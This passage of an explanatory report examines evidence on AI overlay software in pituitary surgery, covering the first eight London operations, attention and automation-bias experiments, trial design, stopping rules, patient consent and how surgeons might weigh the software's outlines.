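| Dixon and colleagues, later experiment | Screw | – | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| | Displaced optic nerve | – | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Students and junior doctors using a model head | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Surgeons watching a video | Swab at the edge | 7 of 24 | – | 12 of 49 |
| | Suture in the centre | 22 of 24 | – | 44 of 49 |

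The later Dixon experiment suggests that putting the overlay on a separate screen, as in London, helps only partly. With that arrangement, more people noticed the screw, but none noticed the nerve. In the model-head experiment, people using ordinary navigation on a separate screen were also less likely to see the clip. Of the 10 people there who used an overlay that appeared only on demand, like London's, just 4 saw the clip.

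The video experiment found no real difference between people with and without an overlay, but they only watched an operation and didn't have to steer anything. The investigators varied the workload by asking some of them to count instrument movements. Three of the 39 who counted noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. The effort of using guidance may therefore do more harm than the lines on the screen. If so, the 19% rise in workload in the pituitary simulation is a concern, even though technical scores improved.

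Hults and colleagues criticise how these experiments measured noticing. Three of the four used two unexpected objects at once, and someone who has spotted one may start looking for others. The groups were also too small to show whether experience protects surgeons. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the difference in the 2013 experiment is too large to ignore. The London hospital has since registered a patient study that counts surgeon distraction and disruption of the team as safety outcomes, according to the copy of the registry entry published by Syfrah (2026). The study shows the display to residents and nurses instead of the lead surgeon.

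### A trial that could answer the safety question

A better trial would deliberately show surgeons some wrong guidance. Suppose 30 trainees and 30 experts, from several hospitals, each perform a series of simulated pituitary operations. They do some without guidance and most with a correct outline of the sella, in random order. In one operation, after they have had time to get used to the system, the outline wrongly extends over a carotid artery.

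The wrong outlines should come from the software's real failures on recordings, because surgeons would easily reject absurd ones and the trial would make the system look safer than it is. Some should carry a high confidence label, as they could in the operating theatre. Surgeons should get the same briefing as before a real operation, so that they know the software can be wrong but not when. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, an online experiment with 70 clinicians, studied how the design of the display affects trust, but with a simulator researchers can also see where a surgeon who trusts the software opens the bone.

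Other surgeons should operate on the same anatomy without an outline, so that the investigators can tell whether the outline or the difficult anatomy caused a mistake. The investigators would record the distance from the edge of the opening to each artery, and whether the surgeon used the Doppler probe. Raters would score technical skill from recordings that do not show the overlay.

Surgeons who catch a wrong outline will probably be more suspicious afterwards, so each surgeon's first wrong outline matters most. The trial therefore gets only about one clean measurement per surgeon and needs many surgeons. If 6 of the 60 opened over the artery, the estimate of *w* would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 20%. If none of the 30 experts did, the upper bound for experts would be just under 10%. That bound is still too high to call the system safe, but the result would be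 far more informative than one from a trial with four experts.

The unexpected event should be tested in a different operation, ideally with other surgeons, so that it does not make anyone more alert to the wrong outline. It could be an exposed optic nerve or a swab left at the edge of the picture. Half the surgeons would have a correct outline on display when the event occurred, and half would have none. Following the criteria of Hults and colleagues, each surgeon would be shown only one such event, would not need to find it to complete the task, and would be asked directly afterwards whether he or she had seen it. The investigators should repeat the workload questionnaire over several sessions to see whether the extra effort fades.

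The trial should finish with the guidance switched off. Velicki and colleagues call this the critical test of teaching with AI, and recommend simulating lost navigation, incorrect prompts and conflicts between the software and the surgeon's findings. For several weeks, half the trainees would practise with the overlay and half without it. Both groups would then operate without it, and in a further session the software would fail partway through. If the trainees who had practised with the overlay did worse, that practice would have raised *a*, their risk of opening over an artery when the software is unavailable, as it was in two of the eight London operations.

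## The first operations on patients

When surgeons take guidance software from the simulator into a real operation, they expose a patient to risks that nobody has measured. Drug makers follow a fixed series of trials, but surgeons have often tried a new technique first and reported the results later. IDEAL, a framework that surgeons and researchers updated in 2019, gives surgery a comparable series of stages. The name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. For devices, it adds a preclinical stage, numbered 0.

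### What each stage has to settle

| Stage | Who takes part | Question | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: preclinical | No patients | Is it ready to try? | Good results on recordings and simulators |
| 1: idea | A handful of patients, usually one team | Can it be done? | It works, and nothing points to a serious danger |
| 2a: development | Tens of patients, a few surgeons | What should the finished version be? | The team has stopped making major changes |
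| 2b: exploration | More patients, several hospitals | Do other surgeons get similar results? | Surgeons agree on what to compare and how to measure it |
| 3: assessment | A large comparison, randomised if possible | Is it better than current practice? | The benefits outweigh the harms |
| 4: long-term study | Patients in everyday care | Are there rare or late harms? | – |

A large trial can come too early or too late. If developers are still changing the software every few weeks, a randomised trial will test a version that nobody uses by the time the results appear. If the trial starts after most hospitals have bought the software, few surgeons will agree to operate without it. IDEAL leaves the decision to move to the next stage to judgement and sets no error rate that guidance software must meet.

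The London group followed IDEAL and DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting the first small clinical studies of AI that supports decisions. Researchers following DECIDE-AI should report who used the software, what training the users had, which version ran, what went wrong and how users responded to the output. Complying with the guideline does not show that the software is safe.

### The eight London operations

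Khan and colleagues planned to enrol six adults but enrolled eight, over five operating sessions. Marcus was the attending surgeon every time. The group excluded anyone who had had pituitary surgery in the previous six months or who needed an extended approach, so the trial left out some of the hospital's most difficult cases. However, one participant had already had two operations through the nose.

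Before each operation, the team checked that the video was arriving, the outline appeared and the pedals worked. In the second session the system failed this check for both patients, so the surgeons knew before they started that they would have no overlay. The computer had failed to load an operating system, first normally and then over a network. The team removed the network options and updated the firmware, and the fault did not come back.

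In the other six operations, the surgeons used four versions of the software.

| Operation | Version | What the team saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V1, sella only | The sella outline partly covered a carotid |
| 2 and 3 | – | The system did not start |
| 4 | V2, carotids added | Sella accurate, but only the centre of the carotid ridge outlined |
| 5 | V2.1 | Sella and carotids satisfactory |
| 6 | V2.1 | Sella and carotids only partly correct |
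| 7 | V2.2 | Centre of the sella correct despite distorted anatomy, carotids not outlined |
| 8 | V2.2 | Sella accurate, carotids better than in the previous session |

The carotid outlines seem to have improved as the software changed, but the patients were different too. Operations 5 and 6 took place in the same session with the same software version, yet their results differed noticeably. The sixth patient had already had two operations, which may well explain the difference.

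No patient had a surgical complication, but three developed hormone deficiencies that needed treatment. Two needed treatment for low blood sodium, and one of those two had surgery without the software. Khan and colleagues say these results are consistent with those of the hospital's earlier patients.

Blinded reviewers also scored surgical technique from the recordings. Scores averaged 27.2 out of 30 in the six operations with the software and 28.6 in earlier operations at the hospital. The group sees no meaningful decline. The 1.4-point gap is larger than the spread it reports for the earlier scores (0.8 points), but the two operations in which the software failed averaged 27.0, so there is little reason to attribute the lower scores to the overlay.

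None of the six operations had a complication, so the 95% upper bound on the complication rate is 39%, as calculated earlier. After the first four operations, it was 53%. Surgeons used the latest version on only two patients, and the bound for that version alone is 78%. The group plans more changes before the next stage, which will therefore start with a version that no surgeon has used in an operation.

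The reviewers found no significant distraction of the surgeon. However, the team noticed more curiosity about the device in the first operation and when the carotid outlines appeared, which suggests that some attention went to the screen. In questionnaires, users rated the system 4.8 out of 5 for feasibility and 78 out of 100 for usability, but their trust in it was only moderate (4.3 out of 7). Only four people gave these ratings: a scrub nurse and three surgeons, including Marcus, who led the project.

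### Who saw the overlay, and when

According to the copy of the trial registration published by Syfrah, the software's output would appear on tablets for residents and nurses "rather than the lead surgeon", though the same entry also describes a "supplementary monitor". In the operating theatre, the outline appeared on the endoscope equipment's built-in second monitor, which the team otherwise hardly uses. Khan and colleagues, however, list the attending surgeon among the four people who interacted with it, along with a senior fellow, a resident and the nurse.

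So the lead surgeon had access to the outline just before the team opened the bone and the dura. The study can't show whether the outline influenced him. Khan and colleagues focused on the software's errors and acknowledge that they paid less attention to times when it might have improved a surgeon's decision.

Published counts of the operations differ because they come from different dates. The registry posted the trial on 5 May 2026 with an estimated start of 1 June, but the first operation took place in May. *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, the study's June preprint, covers six patients and four successful uses. By September, The Pituitary Foundation was reporting six successful uses. The journal version, published on 3 October, covers eight patients and the same six uses. It numbers the operating sessions but does not date them. The fifth session,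 which added the last two patients, must have taken place between the preprint and the Foundation's article.

### The August publicity

UCL and its hospital trust announced the first operation on 27 August. In a statement reposted by Human Progress, UCL claimed that the first use of AI to support a neurosurgeon in real time "has protected the sight of a man having a brain tumour removed". It added that the software highlighted critical structures and helped the team identify risky areas to avoid. In *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight*, Iraola Iribarren (2026) went further and described surgery "guided live by artificial intelligence".

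The journal paper doesn't support this account of the first operation. The software used that day outlined only the sella, with part of the outline lying over a carotid, and marked no structures to avoid. It did not outline the optic nerves, and the paper doesn't report that it did so in any later operation. The patient woke up able to see much better, but removing a tumour that presses on the optic nerves often improves sight, and the surgeons did not use the overlay during the removal.

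The Next Web noted that the announcement did not give the trial's name, size or design. The preprint had already given the size and design in June. It also described the software as an educational aid on a secondary monitor and reported that the software failed to run for two of six patients. Including these facts in the announcement would have given readers a more accurate idea of the trial.

The researchers became more cautious between June and October. In the preprint's abstract, they concluded that the study had demonstrated feasibility and safety, but in the published abstract they claimed only feasibility and listed safety among the subjects for future work. In June they also claimed the first clinical evaluation of live video AI navigation in neurosurgery. By October they had cited an April AENEAS preprint on live use and limited their claim to pixel-level outlines.

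The Pituitary Foundation says in its article that the study was not designed to show that AI reduces complications. It also calls the model very good at recognising hidden anatomical structures, but in testing the model had missed most of the carotid area. brainstrust, a brain tumour charity, more cautiously called the technology an additional source of information for the surgical team.

### Trials of live guidance in other operations

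General surgeons have tested similar software in patients, but their studies are also small and early. Khan and colleagues cite two studies of keyhole gallbladder removal: a 2023 feasibility trial called J-SUMMIT-C-01 and an early clinical evaluation from 2024. That operation is a close parallel to pituitary surgery because the surgeon has to identify the duct and artery that serve the gallbladder before cutting. Mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own can cause a serious injury. A third study, from 2025, tested nerve recognition in bowel surgery.

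These studies have reached IDEAL stage 1 or 2a, so they cannot serve as a model for a randomised trial. Most research on surgical video is less advanced. Khan and colleagues cite a review in which only 13 studies (12%) reported software fast enough for live use.

Some surgeons already want to spread the technology before anyone has shown that it works. Newswav's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* reports that Kapil Sahnan, a British bowel surgeon, hopes such a tool will prevent errors. In Sky News' *Surgeons in UK use new tool powered by AI for first time* (2026), he describes efforts to work out how to "genuinely prove that this is going to be advantageous" and, "more importantly", how to start rolling it out. Under IDEAL, the proof would come first, because a comparison becomes harder to run once surgeons expect to have the tool.

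### Decisions before wider use

The next stage of the London trial will involve about 20 to 30 patients at the same hospital, with more surgical teams. The registry lists August 2028 as the expected completion date for the main measurements. Thirty operations without a complication would still leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the complication rate, so this stage can't settle whether the overlay prevents or causes injuries, but it can reveal faults that occur more often. If the sella outline strayed onto a carotid in 5% of operations, there would be a 79% chance of seeing this at least once in 30 patients.

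That stage should end with a decision on whether the software is ready to be frozen. A reasonable condition would be that the last 15 or 20 patients were all operated on with the same version, and that most of the surgeons had no part in building it. If the developers are still fixing the carotid outlines by then, they should extend the stage and wait to involve other hospitals.

Each new hospital could first run the frozen software out of the surgeons' sight and review the recordings, which would test it on local patients without influencing any operation. The surgeons would switch on the display only if errors stayed within the agreed limit. Khan and colleagues also want to know how surgeons use the system after the initial curiosity has passed, and finding out will take months of ordinary use at each hospital.

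Good results on the second monitor would not be enough to justify moving the overlay to the main screen. The surgeon would no longer have to look away or transfer the outline by eye. But a wrong outline would be harder to ignore, and the surgeon might miss more of what lies outside it, as in the experiments on inattentional blindness. Khan and colleagues say that future versions will support decisions directly once the system meets benchmarks for accuracy and consistency, but they don't give figures for those benchmarks. A suitable benchmark would combine the fixed limit on dangerous overlaps proposed earlier with simulations using deliberately wrong outlines.

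A randomised comparison would need an outcome more common than carotid injury. It could measure how often the surgeon has to go back and widen the opening in the bone. If this happened in 30% of operations without the overlay and 15% with it, each arm would need about 118 patients, by the formula used earlier for injury rates. At its current rate of pituitary operations, the London hospital could fill both arms in roughly 14 to 19 months if every patient took part.

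The trial should also measure how close each opening came to the carotids, because an overlay could reduce the need for widening simply by encouraging larger openings. If the overlay stayed on the second monitor, the main recording would look the same in both arms, so reviewers could score it without knowing whether the surgeon had seen an outline.

### When to stop

The methods section of the London paper does not set a number or type of error that would stop the trial. A team planning the next stage could write stopping rules in advance.

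| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A surgeon injures a carotid or optic nerve in an operation with the overlay | Enrol nobody else until outside experts have reviewed the recording |
| The sella outline covers part of a carotid | Switch off the overlay for that operation, and retest the software before the next patient |
| The same error happens in a second patient | Hide the output from surgeons until a corrected version passes on fresh recordings |
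| The outline freezes, or the surgeon notices a lag | Switch off the overlay for the rest of the operation |
| The developers change the model | Restart the count of operations without an error |

A stopping rule should usually halt a trial of bad software without often interrupting a trial of good software. If surgeons normally injure a carotid artery in 0.3% of operations, the chance of at least one such injury in 30 patients is about 9% even if the overlay has no effect. Pausing after a single injury would therefore seldom interrupt the trial needlessly, and the review might clear the software.

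The rule about a second overlap can be checked in the same way. Software that met the earlier limit of 1 overlap in 200 operations would have only a 1% chance of producing two or more in 30 patients. Software that overlapped the artery in 1 operation in 10 would have an 82% chance. The rule would still miss this less accurate software nearly a fifth of the time, so it can't replace testing on recordings.

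Under these rules, the London team would have had to retest its software after the first operation. Retesting would have been reasonable for a fault of this kind, even though early trials exist partly to find such faults.

Someone outside the project should decide whether the trial continues. Marcus both operated and led the research, and anyone in that position would find it hard to judge an ambiguous error harshly. The independent reviewer should see the recordings soon after each session, because a surgeon who is operating may not notice an outline briefly crossing an artery.

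### What patients should be told

All the London patients gave informed consent. According to Iraola Iribarren, the first told reporters he had agreed because doctors can't learn, and medicine can't progress, unless patients join research. That is a good reason to join a trial that offers patients no expected benefit, as long as they know this.

Later patients who have read that AI saved a man's sight could easily think that refusing to join the trial means accepting less safe surgery. The person explaining the study should correct this belief directly.

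Patient.info's *AI in Endoscopic Transsphenoidal Surgery*, a plain-language summary of the trial that is separate from the hospital's consent form, says there are no known risks. It also says surgery will be exactly the same whether or not patients join, with the AI's output shown on separate screens to other members of the team. This does not match the trial as it was carried out, because the lead surgeon could see the AI's outline while deciding where to open the bone. The software harmed nobody in six operations, but a misleading outline or a distracted surgeon is a foreseeable risk.

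A more accurate explanation could still be short:

> The software draws a line around the area where it may be safe to open the bone. Your surgeon can see this line on a second screen. Surgeons here have used the software in six patients. In the first operation, the line partly covered a main artery to the brain, but the patient was not harmed. In two other operations, the system did not start. We do not know whether the software makes surgery safer or more dangerous. You can have the same operation without it.

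The hospital would need to update the numbers as the trial went on. Patients should also hear that the version used in their operation may be new, and that the team will switch it off if it does not work properly.

Consent should also cover the recordings. The London team filmed the operating theatre as well as the surgery, and added each patient's images to the training data for the next version. The hospital can delete a recording if a patient withdraws, but it can't easily remove what a trained network has learned from those images. Patients should therefore be able to agree to the overlay but refuse to let their images be used for training, and should know before the operation how long they have to change their minds.

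## How a surgeon should weigh the guidance

When a surgeon is ready to open the front wall of the sella, the second screen may show an outline of the safe area with a percentage beside it. In most operations, the outline will probably match the surgeon's own plan, and both will be right. In a few, one of them is wrong, but the screen looks much the same as usual.

The procedure below is one way to handle this. It suits a display like London's, which stays off until someone presses a pedal.

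1. Before showing the overlay, say where you would open the bone, where you think each carotid runs and which landmarks you cannot see.
2. Clear the view, then show the overlay.
3. Compare the outline with what you said.
4. If they differ, or if the view is still poor, check with something that does not rely on the camera.
5. While you are in doubt, take the step that is easiest to undo.

### The reasons for each step, and the cost

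Surgeons who say what they think before seeing the AI's outline keep their opinion separate from it. Those who have already seen the outline can't know what they would have thought without it, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right. Speaking first takes a few seconds but gives only partial protection. Participants in the London still-image study also committed themselves first, and some of their drawings still got worse. A surgeon who has announced a plan may also feel bound to defend it.

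Clearing the view helps the software as well as the surgeon. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with the same AI. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. How a surgeon handles an endoscope probably has a similar effect, so washing the lens and centring the sella should produce a better outline. Most surgeons would want to do both before opening the bone anyway.

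Agreement between the surgeon and the software is reassuring only if they could have erred independently, but both are working from the same image. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of similar software for gallbladder surgery, notes that most of these systems use only two-dimensional video. The surgeon can also draw on touch, earlier scans and knowledge of how anatomy varies. The software cannot rule out a duct that is out of view or an artery hidden behind blood.

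The independent check should therefore use another kind of evidence. A smeared lens affects neither the Doppler probe nor navigation. Surgeons routinely use both just before opening the bone, so the check doesn't have to add a step.

The stronger objection is that the overlay increased workload by 19% in the simulation trial. A surgeon who has to reconcile a plan, an outline, a percentage, a probe and a scan may miss something else. One remedy is to look at the overlay once, make the comparison and switch it off before drilling.

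The last step is to consider whether an error could be undone. A surgeon can widen a small opening later but can't undo a hole in a carotid. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, use the term recoverability for whether the operator can recognise a failure and rescue the patient before the error becomes irreversible. To keep errors recoverable, the surgeon might start near the midline or thin the bone before removing it. Caution also carries risk, because a cramped opening can hide tumour. In a patient who is bleeding, waiting may be harder to undo than acting.

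### What "safe" and "danger" are worth

A made-up example shows how much the software's reading should change the surgeon's mind. Suppose 1% of the entry points surgeons choose lie over a carotid artery. The software labels 5% of these dangerous points "safe", along with 90% of the safe points, and labels the rest "danger". In 10,000 operations, the results would be as follows.

| | Software says "safe" | Software says "danger" | Total |
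|---|---|---|---|
| Over a carotid | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Not over a carotid | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Share over a carotid | 0.06% | 8.8% | 1% |

The general formula for the risk that remains after "safe" is

risk = *r* × *m* / (*r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *s*)

where *r* is the risk before anyone consults the software, *m* is the share of dangerous points it wrongly calls "safe", and *s* is the share of safe points it correctly calls "safe".

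More than nine in ten warnings are false. A surgeon who did 50 of these operations a year would see about five warnings a year, and a correct one roughly every two years. That surgeon would learn from experience to ignore warnings, which would be a mistake because the risk is about 9% after a warning, compared with 1% before it. If a Doppler check takes a minute, checking every warning would take about 18 hours over the 10,000 operations and could find 95 dangerous points, or one for every 11 minutes of checking.

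After a warning, a negative Doppler check lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. Suppose the probe misses one artery in ten and correctly finds no flow at 95% of safe points. Of the points with a warning, about 10 dangerous ones and 940 safe ones would then pass the check. The risk at those points would be about 1%, the same as before the warning.

The case for skipping the Doppler after "safe" depends on a miss rate of 5%. At that rate, which assumes a clear view, "safe" removes 94% of the risk, and by the same arithmetic surgeons would spend about 30 hours checking for each dangerous point they found. If blood hides the artery from both the surgeon and the software, and the miss rate rises to 50%, "safe" removes less than half of the risk, leaving about 0.6%.

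Surgeons also choose worse entry points when blood obscures their view. If 3% of the points they chose in those conditions lay over an artery, a point the AI marked "safe" would still have a 1.7% chance of lying over one. That is higher than the risk when a surgeon relies on judgement alone in a clear view.

The software in this example is also much better at finding arteries than the London software was in advance testing, when it found only 13.6% of the labelled carotid area. If the London software also had a 13.6% chance of marking a dangerous entry point, the risk at a point with no carotid outline would still be about 0.9%. Later versions may do better, but until someone measures them, a surgeon should treat a missing carotid outline as no information.

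### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, an American society of surgeons, links this bias to the mental shortcuts surgeons use to decide quickly under pressure. Most experiments that measure it come from other parts of medicine.

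The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

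Those gaps overstate the harm, because they include the help that a correct suggestion gives. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a more useful comparison between physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis and physicians who did not. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion made the same mistake as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and those who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). The display may therefore account for only 17 of the 57 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The 40% is also a warning, because those physicians made the AI's mistake without seeing its suggestion.

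*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment that compared people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw the AI's. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6. The losses are much smaller than in the mammography experiment, perhaps partly because participants had already given their own answer.

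On those figures, students would still gain 1.7 points on average if the AI were wrong half the time. But that average weights every mistake equally, and in surgery the harm from one opening over an artery outweighs the benefit of many slightly better placed ones.

How often the AI is wrong also affects how people respond to it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which 35 clinicians each received nine correct and three incorrect recommendations from a simulated system while making decisions about injured patients. The researchers put the errors in borderline decisions to make them look realistic, and kept them few so that participants would not lose trust in the system. If an overlay were wrong in only 1 operation in 200, by contrast, surgeons would get almost no practice at noticing its mistakes.

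People also defer more to an output that is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a practical reason to have the Doppler probe ready before anyone presses the pedal.

None of the participants in these experiments was operating. A surgeon can feel the bone and look again from another angle, which should make a wrong outline easier to catch. But a surgeon has less time and more to attend to, so the net effect is hard to predict.

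### When the surgeon rejects good advice

Ignoring the software can harm patients too. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study in which 40 clinicians judged 200 cases of possible knee-ligament injury. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors that remained, or about 1.6 errors per 100 judgements. Without the AI, the clinicians would have avoided those errors but made about nine more per 100 overall.

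The closest surgical evidence comes from Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*. They showed 150 surgeons five recordings of bowel operations, three of which contained a real injury. Half the surgeons watched ordinary video, and the other half watched the same video with software highlighting the pancreas or the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney. With highlighting, 40.0% of surgeons recognised the first ureter injury, compared with 22.7% without it. For the second, the figures were 50.7% and 28.0%. Surgeons who saw the highlighting were not significantly more likely to report an injury where there was none.

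The highlighting helped, but about half the surgeons or more still missed each ureter injury. The result for the pancreas depended on experience. Among surgeons without an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery, 81.3% recognised the injury with highlighting and 63.3% without it. Among certified surgeons, 19 of 27 recognised it with highlighting and 22 of 26 without it. The difference among certified surgeons could easily be due to chance, but it gives experts no reason to assume an overlay will help them.

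Leivaditis and colleagues argue that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-validated system without good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically. That seems right, but it depends on how well the system has been validated. Results from six patients at one hospital are not yet enough to expect surgeons to defer to an overlay.

### Trust that matches the software

Designers can try to prevent both mistakes by helping surgeons recognise when the software is likely to be wrong. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* reports an online test of this idea. The researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery to one of two displays, and 64 finished. Participants drew the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using the software's outline. Of those who finished, the 31 in the basic group saw only the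 outline, while the other 33 also received confidence labels, an explanation of the model and its earlier publications. The software's performance got worse from clip to clip, except on the last one.

After each drawing, participants rated their trust in the software from 1 to 7. The median was 5.00 in both groups when the software performed best, but when it performed worst, the median was 3.00 with the extra information and 3.67 without it (*p* = 0.035). The extra information therefore lowered trust when less trust was warranted. Drawings improved with the software, but average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either the best or the worst clip.

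A trust rating only records how people feel about the software, so better-calibrated trust does not necessarily mean better surgery. A surgeon might rate an outline 3 out of 7 and still trace it, or rightly distrust it but have no better idea where the sella ends. Distrust makes an operation safer only if it leads to an action, such as a Doppler check, and this experiment did not include one.

The lower trust persisted on the final clip, which broke the pattern of decline (3.67 compared with 4.33). If the outline there was good again, the extra information had left participants too suspicious. They received all the extra information together, so the experiment can't show whether the confidence labels, the explanation or the publications made the difference.

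The most promising result is that participants' Dice scores on inaccurate outlines varied less with the extra information. The middle half of the scores covered a range of 0.07 with it and 0.21 without it. This could matter a great deal, because injuries come from the worst drawings rather than the average one. To find out, researchers would have to measure how far the worst drawings extended towards a carotid.

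Results from other fields are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, the explanations or displays made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy. In 22, some types of explanation increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. Some studies evidently found both benefits and drawbacks.

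Surgeons want to see how certain the software is. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five ways of supplementing an outline. The two rated highest were a colour map of the software's certainty (average 4.18 out of 5) and a percentage like the one in the London system (4.08), but the difference is too small to show which surgeons preferred. The map seems more useful for safety because it could show whether the software is uncertain about the side nearest the artery, which a single percentage can't show.

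A score for how closely the scene resembles the training images came third, at 3.80. It might help most in distorted anatomy, where an outline shown with high confidence can be badly wrong. However, the surgeons rated mock-ups on one still image, so the survey shows which displays they like without testing whether any would help them operate. Any percentage on such a display would also need checking against real results.

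### Trainees, experts and the loss of skill

Trainees change their minds most readily after seeing an outline, so they should point out the sella and both carotids to the supervising surgeon before it appears. A trainee who then changes their mind should name the visible landmark that justifies the change, because the outline alone is not an adequate reason. This slows the operation a little, but a supervisor would often ask these questions anyway.

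An overlay probably helps experts most by prompting them to look again. But they may dismiss a correct outline too quickly, especially after a run of false warnings. They can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them check. For example, they might decide to use the Doppler whenever the outline's edge falls inside the planned opening.

Skills that experts already have might also fade. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on live video of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution in interpreting the result.

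Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the question differently in Norway, following 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Inexperienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

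The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. They also point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. If doctors carry that habit into unaided examinations, they could miss more.

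The Norwegian trial, however, can't rule out a lasting loss. The 95% confidence interval for experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors also gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss.

Surgeons should be careful about applying either result to an overlay, because finding a growth is a visual search, while opening the sella also depends on touch and planning. Velicki and colleagues say that nobody has established that AI erodes manual skill in heart surgery, though they consider it plausible. A pituitary team could check for a loss of skill by leaving the overlay off in a regular share of operations and comparing the recordings. Trainees might never learn to find the sella unaided, so they should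 show they can before they use the overlay routinely.

### When the surgeon and the software disagree

The surgeon responsible for the patient decides. If a trainee is operating, that means the supervising surgeon, and the trainee should stop until the supervisor has looked. The responsible surgeon's first opinion can still be wrong, so a sensible rule is to check whenever the software gives a warning and never to skip a check because it shows "safe".

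| Disagreement | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|
| The surgeon thinks the entry point is safe, but the software places it outside the sella | Use the Doppler. If it finds no flow, consider starting closer to the midline anyway |
| The surgeon suspects an artery, but the software shows none | Assume there is an artery until the Doppler and navigation both suggest otherwise |
| The surgeon and the software agree that the point is safe, but the Doppler finds flow | Do not open there |
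| The outline jumps about or disappears | Switch off the overlay and rely on the usual checks |
| The surgeon cannot identify the midline or the carotids | Clear the view, use navigation and ask a colleague. If that fails, consider stopping |

This rule could make surgeons too cautious. If they made a smaller opening after every warning, they might leave more tumour behind, usually because of a false alarm. Surgeons should therefore check each warning, and shrink or move the opening only if the check leaves real doubt.

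Other people in the room can see the second screen. A nurse or resident who notices that the outline and the surgeon's plan differ should be able to ask for a pause. They can use Zaletel and colleagues' list of landmarks to ask a specific question, such as whether both carotid ridges are in view.

Hospitals can also push surgeons toward following the software without meaning to. Leivaditis and colleagues warn that a formally advisory recommendation can carry great weight if the institution makes it difficult to deviate from. If surgeons had to write a justification each time they overrode the software, but never when they followed it, following it would be easier and would seem safer, regardless of how a court might later rule.

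A fairer record would cover every use of the overlay. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends noting the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. In pituitary surgery, the operating-room recording could include all three if the surgeon states the plan aloud before pressing the pedal. A reviewer could then count how often the overlay changed a good plan to a bad one, and how often it did the reverse.

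## Detecting and reporting failures

The computer failed to start in two of the London operations, which was obvious to everyone, and the surgeons carried on without the computer. In the first operation, the software made a silent failure, a wrong output that looks normal to the user, when it drew the sella partly over a carotid artery. The London team noticed the error, but a team that misses one has no reason to switch the system off or report the failure.

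### Checks while the software runs

If the network stops but the display keeps drawing its last outline over live video, surgeons may not notice, because they hold the endoscope fairly still just before opening the bone and the outline will look right until the camera moves. A small program called a watchdog can catch this, but it has to run independently of the network so that one crash doesn't stop both. At 24 frames a second, a new outline should arrive about every 42 milliseconds, so the watchdog could hide the overlay when five in a row fail to arrive, after roughly 0.2 seconds.

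The watchdog can also detect lag if each outline is stamped with the time of the frame it came from, but this check misses any delay inside the monitor. Before the operation, a technician can measure the delay between the two screens by moving an instrument in front of the endoscope and filming both monitors with a phone. At 240 frames a second, each frame by which one screen trails the other equals about 4 milliseconds of delay.

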